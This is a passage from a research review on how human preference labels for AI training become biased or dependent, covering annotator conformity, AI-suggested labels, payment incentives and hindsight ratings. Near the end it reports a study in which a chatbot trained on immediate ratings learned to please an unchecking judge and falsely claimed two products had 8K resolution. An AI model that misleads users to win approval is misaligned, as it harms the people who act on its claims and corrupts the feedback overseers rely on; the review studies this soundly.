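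When everyone had the same number of connections, the spread of answers fell by 43%, much as in Zurich. But the error of the group's average also fell, by 10%, and that of its median by 12%. Groups that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's did not improve significantly. People whose first estimates were accurate tended to change them less, so they pulled the others towards the truth. In networks where many more people could see one person's answers than anyone else's, the group followed that person, whether towards the truth or away from it. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect the improvement.

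Whether equal or unequal networks work better depends on how people's first guesses are distributed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Equal influence worked better when first guesses followed a bell-shaped distribution. Concentrated influence worked better when a few guesses were wildly high, because those guesses would have distorted an equal average, and a single influential person was unlikely to have made one of them.

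These results transfer poorly to preference labels. An estimate can move a little towards someone else's, but an annotator choosing between two responses can only keep their choice or switch. Becker lists the effect of influence on such binary choices among the questions researchers had barely studied. Many comparisons also have no true answer for people to move towards. But the experiments show that judgments can lose independence without losing accuracy. A hint from a well-informed colleague can correct an annotator's label, but the corrected label is no longer separate evidence that the colleague was right.

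### Visible votes

Votes on websites are closer to preference labels, because people approve or disapprove of a text. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave new comments on a social news site an artificial up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. The experiment covered more than 100,000 comments, according to the review *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*. An up-vote made further up-votes 32% more likely and raised the final score by 25%. Down-votes had no clear overall effect, because some users followed them while others corrected them. Taylor's summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), adds that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions, not only from a change in who voted.

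Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tested the same idea on Reddit and got partly different results. One artificial up-vote raised the final scores of posts by 11% on average, and a down-vote lowered them by 5%. For comments, the up-vote had no clear effect, but the down-vote lowered scores by 37%. Reddit ranks comments by score, so a down-voted comment also becomes harder to find. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of seeing a low score from the effect of not seeing the comment.

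Popularity can also influence taste. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues let people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked, and showed some of them how often others had downloaded each song. According to Lorenz and colleagues, the result showed that almost any song of average quality could become a hit. If annotators saw a running tally of votes beside each response, the early votes could decide which response won.

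Early opinions do not always sway later ones. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* describes an experiment at the machine learning conference ICML 2020 that varied the opinion of the reviewer who opened the discussion of a paper. The change did not significantly affect the acceptance rate. The reviewers were experts who had already scored the paper themselves, which may have made them harder to sway than someone casually voting on a comment.

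### AI suggestions

The same language model suggestions can influence annotators who never see each other's answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 crowdworkers from Prolific. Most of the workers read excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccination and marked which of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust or family influence. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw only the excerpt, while others also saw GPT-4's suggested themes.

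| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that at least 3 of 5 people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all 5 people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's accuracy, using the majority's labels as the correct answers (F1 score, 0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The ranges cover three ways of presenting the suggestions, one of which told annotators that the suggestions came from an AI. Annotators who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers but no faster. The labels also differed. Without suggestions, 4 of the 200 excerpts counted as describing a decision based on data, compared with 19 when GPT-4's suggestions appeared as text.

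The suggestions may not have made the labels worse, since the themes were open to interpretation and GPT-4 may have pointed out some that people had missed. But the last row of the table shows the risk of evaluating a model against labels it helped to produce. GPT-4 gave the same answers in both cases, and its measured accuracy rose by two thirds because people's labels had moved closer to those answers.

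Suggestions from several models might not solve the problem. When Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the score was 0.62, higher than either model's score against the unassisted annotators. The two models apparently shared interpretations that people did not. Both models are now old, and newer ones may suggest better themes, but their suggestions would still be a common influence on the annotators.

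Every item in Beck and colleagues' table-reading experiment had a correct answer, so the researchers could tell which suggestions were wrong. They asked 2,784 people to check figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions, which they had written but presented as AI-generated. People caught 82% of the figures with a mistyped digit or similar slip, about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

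A majority vote would widen this gap. With five voters, the majority catches an error 96% of the time if each person has an 82% chance of catching it, but only 18% of the time if each has a 31% chance, which is worse than one person alone. The voters here share a misunderstanding even though they do not influence one another, and adding more people who share it makes the wrong answer look more certain.

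The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many errors the suggestions caused. People might have misread the difficult tables anyway. The experiment does show that some people accept suggestions more readily than others, because those with a favorable view of AI missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, which suggests the problem was not simply a lack of effort.

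In preference labeling, Skywork's annotators come closest to this situation, because they worked from AI-written guidelines and could consult chatbots. The resulting reward model was better, so a shared aid can be useful, but Skywork's benchmark scores don't measure whether the annotators' remaining errors became more alike.

### Annotators who consult chatbots

Annotators may also use a chatbot without the developer's knowledge. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated, from keystrokes and the style of the text, that 33–46% of MTurk workers used a language model on a task summarizing abstracts. The study noted that crowdworkers have a financial reason to do so, because it lets them finish more tasks.

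More recent estimates depend heavily on the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two sites, both times requiring participants to have had more than 98% of their past work approved. It flagged 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on MTurk for using language models. On MTurk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, while none did on Prolific. This could mean that a group was working together or one person was operating several accounts.

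Other studies give different figures, partly because they count different things. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users surveyed said they had used a language model for some of their survey work. That figure includes anyone who had ever done so, so it does not contradict the 8% for a single survey. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that looked for automated respondents instead of people getting help. It found very little sign of AI agents on most platforms. On MTurk, 16% of the data looked automated, but the answers were poor, which suggested simpler scripted bots.

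These studies all concern surveys or writing tasks. A person who asks a chatbot which of two responses is better and clicks on that one leaves much less evidence than someone who submits a paragraph the chatbot wrote. Chatbot use could therefore be harder to detect in preference labeling, but it could also be rarer, because clicking without help is already easy.

To estimate how much this could matter, suppose some annotators copy the same chatbot's choices, the rest judge independently, and all are equally accurate. Two annotators' errors are then linked only if both copy the chatbot, so the correlation between their errors is the square of the share who copy. The table applies this to three of the percentages above, treating everyone they cover as a copier.

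| Share who copy the chatbot | Correlation | Five labels are worth | Upper limit for any number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.006 | 4.9 | 156 |
| 33% | 0.11 | 3.5 | 9 |
| 84% | 0.71 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

These are worst cases, since people may use different chatbots, ask in different ways or ignore the advice. But they suggest that a little copying does almost no harm to a project with five labels per item, while widespread copying makes the extra labels nearly useless. A project that bought labels from MTurk to check a chatbot's judgments could end up checking them against answers from the same chatbot.

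### What researchers have measured in preference data

Researchers have documented many of the conditions that make preference labels dependent on one another, but they have seldom measured the dependence. Developers have reported that a small number of people produced some datasets. The difference in scores between HelpSteer3's two vendors could come from habits shared by annotators at the same vendor, or from the prompts. In PluriHarms, some annotators were harsher than others across the whole set, so ratings by the same person are correlated.

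The rest is inferred from other tasks. The effect of a shared item order comes from older annotation work on tweets, translations and sentences. The evidence on visible votes comes from news sites, and the evidence on AI suggestions comes from conversations and emissions tables. Annotators who discuss difficult cases in an online forum could come to share a mistake. However, the related internet addresses on MTurk are only an indirect sign of coordination, and they come from a survey. Annotators may also give similar labels because they are all guessing what the developer wants.

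Most InstructGPT comparisons have only one label, so nobody can check whether two contractors made the same mistake on the same pair. Datasets with several labels per pair allow that check only if researchers also know which response is better. Otherwise, they can't distinguish a shared error from shared good judgment.

### Why high agreement can mislead

Developers often treat inter-annotator agreement as a measure of quality, since careful people who understand the task should usually reach the same answer. But annotators also agree when they make errors for the same reason. In the example of five annotators who are each right 70% of the time, any two agree on 58% of items if their errors are independent, and on 79% if all five follow the same cue on half of the items. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rises from 0.16 to 0.58, while the accuracy of the majority label falls from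 84% to 77%.

A developer who saw 79% agreement and assumed that annotators' errors were independent would conclude that each annotator was right 88% of the time and the majority 99%. Similarly, the 73% agreement among OpenAI's contractors would imply that each was right about 84% of the time if every comparison had a right answer and their errors were independent. If the contractors agreed partly because they shared a shortcut, their real accuracy would be lower.

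Beck and colleagues object to earlier studies that used agreement to show that AI suggestions produce good labels, because annotators who see the same suggestion will agree more whether or not it is correct. They also cite research from 2010 which found that people's errors are more systematic when they correct a machine's labels than when they label from scratch.

Developers write guidelines partly to make annotators agree. Annotators should apply a guideline in the same way when the developer wants to know whether code meets a written standard. But if the developer wants to know which code users would prefer, a guideline that gives too much weight to comments in the code will bias every label in the same direction. The labels and the agreement rate would be identical in both cases, so whether the agreement reflects quality depends on what the developer meant to measure.

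Agreement between people is better evidence when they don't share an influence that could have caused it. In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people who saw GPT-4's suggestions agreed with one another on the suggested themes far more often than people who saw none, which showed that much of their agreement came from the suggestions.

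## Do annotators give their own view or the one they think is wanted?

Guessing what the developer wants is only one reason an annotator might label against her own preference. Suppose she is comparing two jokes about a priest and picks the tamer joke B, although she finds joke A funnier and thinks it harmless. She might be embarrassed to have it on record that she prefers A. She might have read on an online forum that everyone else picks B. She might expect a reviewer to count A as a mistake and give her less work. Or the guidelines might tell annotators to avoid jokes about religion, in which case she is doing what the developer asked.

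The developer sees only a label for B in every case, but the reasons behind it need different remedies, even though people often call them all social pressure. Anonymity would help with the embarrassment, an example of social desirability bias, which is the tendency to give the answer one expects others to approve of. Keeping annotators apart would stop them from following a group, and changing how work is checked and paid for would remove the fear of the reviewer. If she is following the guidelines, nothing needs fixing unless the developer wanted her own opinion.

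### Conformity and embarrassment

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each participant answered after several actors, posing as fellow participants, had given the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people, each in a group with five actors. Participants answered wrongly 33% of the time, which matches Asch's findings. Paying for correct answers reduced this to 25%. When the group gave opinions on political statements instead, participants conformed to the group's opinion 38% of the time.

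Other replications have had mixed results. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* cites one in which the effect became unreliable when the task was more ambiguous than comparing lines. Most preference labeling is also more ambiguous than that. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 replication with 76 political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, 59% of whom conformed at least once. The students conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

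Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people follow a group because they think the others may know better, from normative influence, where they follow it to avoid standing out, even if they think the others are wrong. Researchers can separate the two by letting some participants answer in private, where they have no reason to fear disapproval. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* accepts this logic but notes that, in the usual design, the participant answers in private while everyone else answers aloud, an odd arrangement that could itself affect the answers.

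Informational influence can correct an annotator's mistake, while normative influence changes the label without changing the annotator's mind. The effect of payment in Franzen and Mader's experiment suggests that some participants could see the right answer but gave the wrong one anyway. Franzen and Mader also measured participants' need for social approval and found no convincing link with conformity, so wanting to look good and going along with a group may be fairly separate tendencies.

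Even a single interviewer can cause social desirability bias. Survey researchers have long known that people admit to more embarrassing things on a form or website than to an interviewer. In an experiment published in 2008, Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau randomly assigned recent university graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a website. They then checked the graduates' answers about their studies against university records. Graduates who used the website disclosed more sensitive information than those who spoke to an interviewer, and their answers were more accurate.

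Most annotators already work alone at a computer, which should reduce this bias. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) cites a coin-tossing experiment in which people cheated more when they reported the result to a machine than to a person, which suggests that people care less about how they look to software. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), an interview study of annotators who related their judgments of fairness to their own social position, one man said he was much more comfortable entering his details by himself. But platforms can link every label to a worker's account, and a reviewer may look at the label later.

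No published experiment appears to have varied anonymity or monitoring while people give preference labels, so nobody can say how much social desirability bias these labels contain. In the slides for *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), survey researchers list social desirability and interviewer effects among the known problems of surveys and ask whether labels have the same ones.

### When matching pays

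Payment can push annotators towards the expected answer even if they don't care what anyone thinks of them. Suppose an annotator prefers A but expects 70% of other annotators to choose B, and the platform pays her a 10-cent bonus if her label matches that of one other annotator. She can expect to earn an average bonus of 3 cents by choosing A and 7 cents by choosing B. The gap is wider if she has to match the majority of several annotators, because the majority is more likely to favor B than any one annotator is.

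| Her label must match | Average bonus for choosing A | Average bonus for choosing B | Cost of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other annotator | 3.0 cents | 7.0 cents | 4.0 cents |
| The majority of 5 others | 1.6 cents | 8.4 cents | 6.7 cents |
| The majority of 15 others | 0.5 cents | 9.5 cents | 9.0 cents |

If every annotator has the same expectation and chooses the response they expect to pay more, they all choose B. The developer then gets unanimous labels instead of the 70–30 split they should have found. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70–30 split implies a score gap of 0.85, but a wider gap always fits unanimous labels for a pair better, so those labels set no upper limit on the gap the reward model learns.

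The shared expectation can be wrong. If 60% of the annotators prefer A but all of them expect the others to choose B, they will all choose B and collect the bonus, and nobody will find out that the expectation was wrong.

Paying annotators a bonus for agreeing with each other does less harm when they have no reason to think their views are unusual. An annotator who knows nothing about the others' tastes may reasonably use her own as the best guide to theirs. On a factual question, she may expect the others to look up the answer, so the best way to match them is to look it up too. The bonus distorts labels most when an annotator knows she is in the minority, so it mainly removes the views that a developer would need in order to learn how people differ.

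Franzen and Mader's payments had the opposite effect because the researchers knew which line was the right length and could reward people for resisting the group. A question of taste has no correct answer for a platform to reward. If the platform pays annotators for matching a reviewer's opinion instead, they have a reason to learn that reviewer's preferences.

Some annotators have an incentive to give the answer they think is wanted. OpenAI selected its InstructGPT contractors partly for agreement with its researchers, and some expert annotators fear losing their contracts over one low rating. These facts don't show how often annotators label against their own preference. Having them label the same items again wouldn't reveal this either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" in an unintended way will pass a test-retest check, and so will one who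 always correctly predicts the reviewer's judgment.

### How people behave when an AI learns from them

Annotators may also change their answers to influence the model. The most direct evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

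Treiman and colleagues (2023) had people recruited through Prolific respond to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half described as coming from an AI and half from another person. They told some participants that their choices would train an AI, and told a control group nothing about training. The researchers counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair.

In the first experiment, which had 217 participants, those training an AI expected to face it in a later session. They rejected more unfair offers than the control group, but they may have done so to get better offers later. The second experiment, with 339 participants, therefore added a group who knew that only other people would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI they would face themselves. The table converts the reported test statistics into approximate standard deviations of participants' acceptance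 rates.

| Who would face the AI later | People training the AI | People in the control group | Drop in acceptance of unfair offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant (first experiment) | 110 | 103 | 0.36 standard deviations |
| The participant (second experiment) | 127 | 101 | 0.62 standard deviations |
| Only other people (second experiment) | 107 | 101 | 0.69 standard deviations |

These effects are moderate, but participants gave up very little money. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents, and less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues note that people might behave differently with more at stake.

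Part of the effect may be social desirability bias. In every round, participants who were training an AI saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI", while the control group saw no webcam. The picture may have made some participants feel watched and led them to reject unfair offers.

The fullest report is *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), which covers five experiments. It again found that people rejected more unfair offers when training an AI, whether or not they could benefit. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from WashU, the researchers' university. The researchers also invited participants to play again, telling them that no AI would learn from their choices this time. Those who had trained an AI earlier still rejected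 more unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behavior had become a habit, though some people may have wanted to stay consistent, or may really have become less tolerant of unfair offers.

Knowing that they are training an AI may not be enough to change people's behavior. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to train an AI but chose not to read how it would use their data. They behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. A longer explanation had about the same effect as a short one. But participants chose whether to read, so the difference may arise because people who care more about fairness are also more curious about where their data go.

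In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), participants divided money, and their decisions trained an algorithm that would affect later participants. They became more generous only when the algorithm might also harm them personally. This conflicts with Treiman and colleagues' finding that people make the same effort for others as for themselves, but the two games differ in too many ways to tell why.

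Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite Treiman and colleagues' work as evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgments to instill norms in a model. That claim goes beyond the experiments, in which participants were dividing money and lost some by rejecting an offer. Annotators lose nothing by choosing the fairer or politer response, which could make such choices more common. But they have usually been training models since their first day, so they may have no other way of labeling to depart from.

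### Beliefs about what the model can do

An annotator's choice can also depend on how capable she thinks the model is. Suppose one response gives a drug dose and the other tells the user to ask a pharmacist. She has confirmed that the dose is correct, but she doubts that the model would get the next one right. She will choose the first response if she thinks about which is better, but she may choose the second if she thinks about what the model should learn to do.

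Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues tested this idea in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), using videos of a simulated self-driving car. Before labeling, one group watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no such video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and left less room for error.

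People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious driving more often than people who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the safe-car group about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either other group.

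The p-value makes the result look more secure than it is. Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people but analyzed 46 per group, mainly because many failed checks that required them to strongly prefer good driving and be extremely confident in that preference. They also kept only the answers in which participants were extremely confident. Participants reported their confidence after watching the first video, so the video could have affected which participants and answers were kept. The video may also have made people more worried about crashes in general, though their written comments suggest that it changed their opinion of this particular car.

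Dandekar and colleagues argue that annotators should take the model's limits into account. In their example, a short road runs along a cliff and a longer one runs inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a label favoring it could teach an imperfect driver to go over the edge. They simulated this with an agent crossing a grid with cliffs. When half of the agent's moves were random, labels made with this in mind led to an average score of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for labels made assuming perfect control. When the agent had perfect control, labels made assuming so led to an average of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for labels made assuming half the moves would be random. But accurate beliefs about the agent didn't always give the best score. When 10% of moves were random, labels made assuming perfect control did best.

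They also prove a limit on the damage in a simplified setting with error-free labels. If the annotator misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent's expected total reward falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 point can cost at most 10 points.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators a representative sample of what the model currently does. They warn that a developer could steer the labels by choosing which examples to show. Nobody has yet shown that annotators' beliefs about a language model's abilities similarly affect how they compare its answers.

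### What annotators are for

Whether annotators *should* give the answer developers want depends on why developers are asking them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible roles. On the extension account, annotators stand in for developers who don't have time to judge every case, so they should answer as the developers would. On the evidence account, they give developers new information about facts or about what a community thinks. On the authority account, they help decide how the model should behave because they represent the public, and developers have reason to comply even when they disagree.

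The questions in this table are adapted from Coyne's examples.

| Role of annotators | A question that suits it | Effect of following the designers' views |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | Which answer best fits company policy? | This is the annotators' job |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is this answer true? | Hides anything the designers got wrong |
| Evidence about a community | Would most people find this offensive? | Replaces the community's view with the designers' |
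| Authority | Should the system be able to give this answer? | Takes the decision away from the annotators |

If the annotator with the two jokes is extending the designers' judgment, and their guidelines rule out jokes about religion, B is the correct label whichever joke she finds funnier. If the developer wants to know what people find funny, a label that follows the guidelines is misleading. If she is there to help decide what jokes a chatbot may tell, the designers already made that decision when they wrote the guidelines.

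Guidelines don't always make labels less useful as evidence. An instruction to check the dose in a medical reference helps an annotator find the truth, while an instruction to prefer cautious answers gives her the conclusion in advance. Annotators are also sometimes right to predict other people's preferences. If the question is whether most people would choose B, an annotator who prefers A but expects 70% of people to choose B should say yes. But if the developer has recruited a representative sample and wants each person's own preference, annotators who all answer with the majority's choice turn a 70–30 split into 100–0.

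The accounts also imply different quality checks. Coyne argues that agreement with the designers' labels is a suitable test only if annotators are extending the designers' judgment. Agreement among annotators can also be a suitable test when they are reporting facts. But it makes little sense when they are reporting a community's views or have the authority to decide, because we should expect people in a representative group to disagree.

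Coyne classes InstructGPT as mainly extension, in which annotators apply the researchers' preferences. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered contractors' questions about hard cases in a chat room, and said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's 2022 project fits the evidence account better, in which annotators give their own views, because it let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Both projects mixed the roles to some extent. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers on Slack, which made their judgments less independent. OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognize, though this knowledge seems more useful as evidence than for copying the researchers.

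OpenAI's question may not be inconsistent, although Coyne treats it as slightly so. Coyne allows that designers can want a label to reflect something beyond their own opinion, such as what a community considers harmful. OpenAI's researchers may have wanted contractors to recognize offensive speech that the researchers would miss.

Vague instructions are a more common problem. OpenAI's instructions, for example, didn't specify whose idea of harm contractors should use. One contractor could follow company policy, another her own conscience and a third her guess at what the public considers harmful. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators often agree so little, though the paper doesn't test it. A developer could also remove annotators who disagreed with its staff and then present its model as reflecting the judgment of the public or of experts. Coyne warns that this would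 seem to shift responsibility for harmful answers onto people who never had the power to decide.

One objection to the authority account is that nobody elected the annotators and they answer to the company paying them. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies with power over the government itself, and that a random, representative group of annotators could have some authority if the developer agreed to respect its decisions. Few existing annotator pools have any authority by this standard, and neither OpenAI's contractors nor Anthropic's workers were a representative sample of the public.

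Coyne therefore recommends giving annotators different roles for different questions. Designers could decide on tone themselves and have annotators follow their choices, treat annotators' judgments as evidence of whether a dose is correct or a song lyric is offensive, and give a representative group of annotators authority over political controversies. The developer would still have to decide how much each kind of label counts when they conflict.

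### Teaching as a more considered choice

The choices people make when they know they are teaching an AI may be a better guide for training it than their ordinary choices, although Treiman and colleagues regard the changed behavior in their experiments as a problem for algorithms that try to learn people's unbiased preferences. Someone who accepts $2 out of $10 has decided that $2 is better than nothing, while someone who rejects it to train an AI may be deciding what offers an AI should make to people. A chatbot developer arguably needs the second kind of judgment, because the model will talk to millions of people the annotator will never meet. An annotator who enjoys flattery could sensibly label against it if she thinks a chatbot shouldn't flatter everyone.

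Some of the evidence fits this view. Participants gave up money to make an AI fairer to strangers, and in the 2026 study only the people who had read what would happen to their data changed their behavior. On Coyne's authority account, annotators should know how a developer will use their labels, because they can't take responsibility for a decision they don't know they are making.

However, people who want to influence an AI may choose unwisely or with bad intent. Treiman and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter conversations in 2016. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

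*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested more directly whether people deliberate. In three experiments, some participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals made by them or by others. Accepting low offers would have earned them money immediately and could have taught the AI to accept low offers, letting them keep more for themselves later. They rejected unfair offers anyway, and Treiman and colleagues infer that people rely more on intuition than deliberation when they train AI.

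That inference assumes that someone who thought carefully would have taken the money. But someone could also think it over and refuse because she doesn't want to teach a machine to accept unfair treatment. The choice alone doesn't show whether she refused for that reason or out of a flash of resentment. In the 2023 experiments, participants went through 24 offers in about six minutes, without discussing them or hearing objections, so their choices don't meet the usual conditions for a considered judgment. A better test would be to give people time and counterarguments and see whether they still turn down the $2.

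## Do quick judgments match what people conclude on reflection?

Most annotators choose between two answers within minutes and never learn whether their choice would have helped anyone. Several philosophers and economists have argued that preferences formed this way deserve less weight than those a person would hold under better conditions, though they disagree about what those conditions are.

### Which preferences deserve to count

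In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called moral judgments "considered" when people make them without the common causes of error. He set aside judgments made hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or with something to gain from the answer. An annotator who fears a bad review, or who has no confidence in her choice, does not meet these conditions. Considered judgments are evidence of a person's sense of justice, but they can still change. People look for principles that fit their judgments and revise either the principles or the judgments until the two agree, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

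In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi made a similar distinction for preferences in general. Manifest preferences are those a person's behavior shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to choosing. A preference label records a manifest preference. If someone wants to know who South Africa's current president is and picks an answer naming Jacob Zuma, her manifest preference is for that answer, but her true preference is for an answer naming the current president. Harsanyi also refused to count antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy, however well informed they were.

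The political theorist Robert Goodin used the term "laundering" for ignoring some of people's preferences. In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), he argued that this can be a way of respecting people, because they have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette but also want to be rid of the craving, and a chatbot user may enjoy flattery but wish she didn't.

The main objection to all three is that somebody has to decide which conditions are good. A developer who trusts only calm annotators will discount people who are angry for a good reason. One who selects the "relevant facts" can steer the result and still present it as the annotators' own view. And since nobody has all the facts, someone must guess what a person's true preferences would be.

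The usual reply is that some conditions are hard to dispute. Few annotators would stand by a choice after learning that they had been misled about the facts or had skipped half of one answer. The reply is much weaker for conditions such as a suitable temperament. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it also fails when values themselves change. If someone starts to want different things through drift, deliberate effort or adaptation to oppressive circumstances, neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed, so more information can't settle which should count.

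### Good for whom, or good of its kind?

Reflection can also change a person's answer by leading them to consider a different question. Suppose a student asks a chatbot to write her history essay, and it writes an excellent one. This may still be bad for the student, who learns nothing, and bad all things considered, because it is unfair to her classmates.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of judgment. A welfare preference concerns what is good for oneself, an all-things-considered preference includes moral and social considerations, and a goodness-of-a-kind judgment concerns how well something meets the standards for its type. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. Adding up those answers might fairly measure the users' immediate welfare, but it leaves out the copyright holders.

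They argue that most preference labels are goodness-of-a-kind judgments, because developers ask how helpful or harmless an answer is rather than what the annotator wants in her own life. If so, a quick label can answer a narrow question well, and the mistake is to treat it as a record of what people value overall. This seems right for tasks with detailed guidelines. When annotators are asked only which answer is better, they may be making any of the three judgments.

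*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes a person's preferences as layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. People tend to give immediate wants extra weight when choosing, so a quick judgment may favor the answer that feels good now over the one that serves a longer-term goal.

### Errors behind a confident tone

Some quick judgments are wrong because the annotator misses a mistake. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident style makes this more likely. They told language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers who hadn't seen those instructions to mark errors in the answers. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves.

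| Style of answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the style of answer that actually contained the most errors. They trusted the cautious answers least, even though those answers had fewer errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer factual claims.

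The instructions told the crowdworkers to look things up on Wikipedia or Google, but the task's design left them little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each of the five styles, so the 24.6% represents about 15 answers. They also knew what they were testing, and they describe their own labels as not strictly unbiased.

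A separate group rated overall quality, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. In an earlier experiment by the same team, a refusal to answer lowered the overall rating far more than a factual error did. This could equally mean that people care little about accuracy or that they missed the errors. More time and better tools would help only with errors that people miss.

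The models in that study are long out of date, but people still seem to use similar shortcuts. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged AI answers over three rounds and kept treating dense text and many references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible.

### Judging after the consequences

Even an annotator who reads carefully may be unable to tell whether an answer is good, because that depends on what happens when someone acts on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with 200 people who shopped with a chatbot's help. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again,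 and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

Half of the participants used a model trained on feedback given straight after the conversation, and the others used one trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome.

| | Model trained on immediate feedback | Model trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome was known | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
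| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value of the decision was −1 if the customer bought an unsuitable product, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought the cheapest suitable product. The two chatbots looked equally good on the first ratings alone. For the first chatbot, those ratings did not correlate significantly with whether the customer had made a good decision.

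The gap between immediate and later ratings is probably larger here than in ordinary use, because the first chatbot was trained on immediate ratings and learned to please a judge that could not check its claims. In one example, it told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. A language model played the judge during training, so the study doesn't test labels that people give in hindsight. Participants changed their ratings after learning one decisive fact, which did not require much reflection.

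In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same change in everyday use. Eight people used a browser extension for two weeks and rated their chatbot conversations. When a participant later opened an email on a related subject, the extension showed them the old conversation and prompted them to rate it again. This produced 71 pairs of ratings, made 44 hours apart on average, mostly for conversations about homework.

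Participants changed their trust ratings 40 times, and 32 of the changes were downward (p = 0.045). One participant had relied on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and repeated it to colleagues with complete confidence, until one of them said the policy had been repealed. But another raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject.

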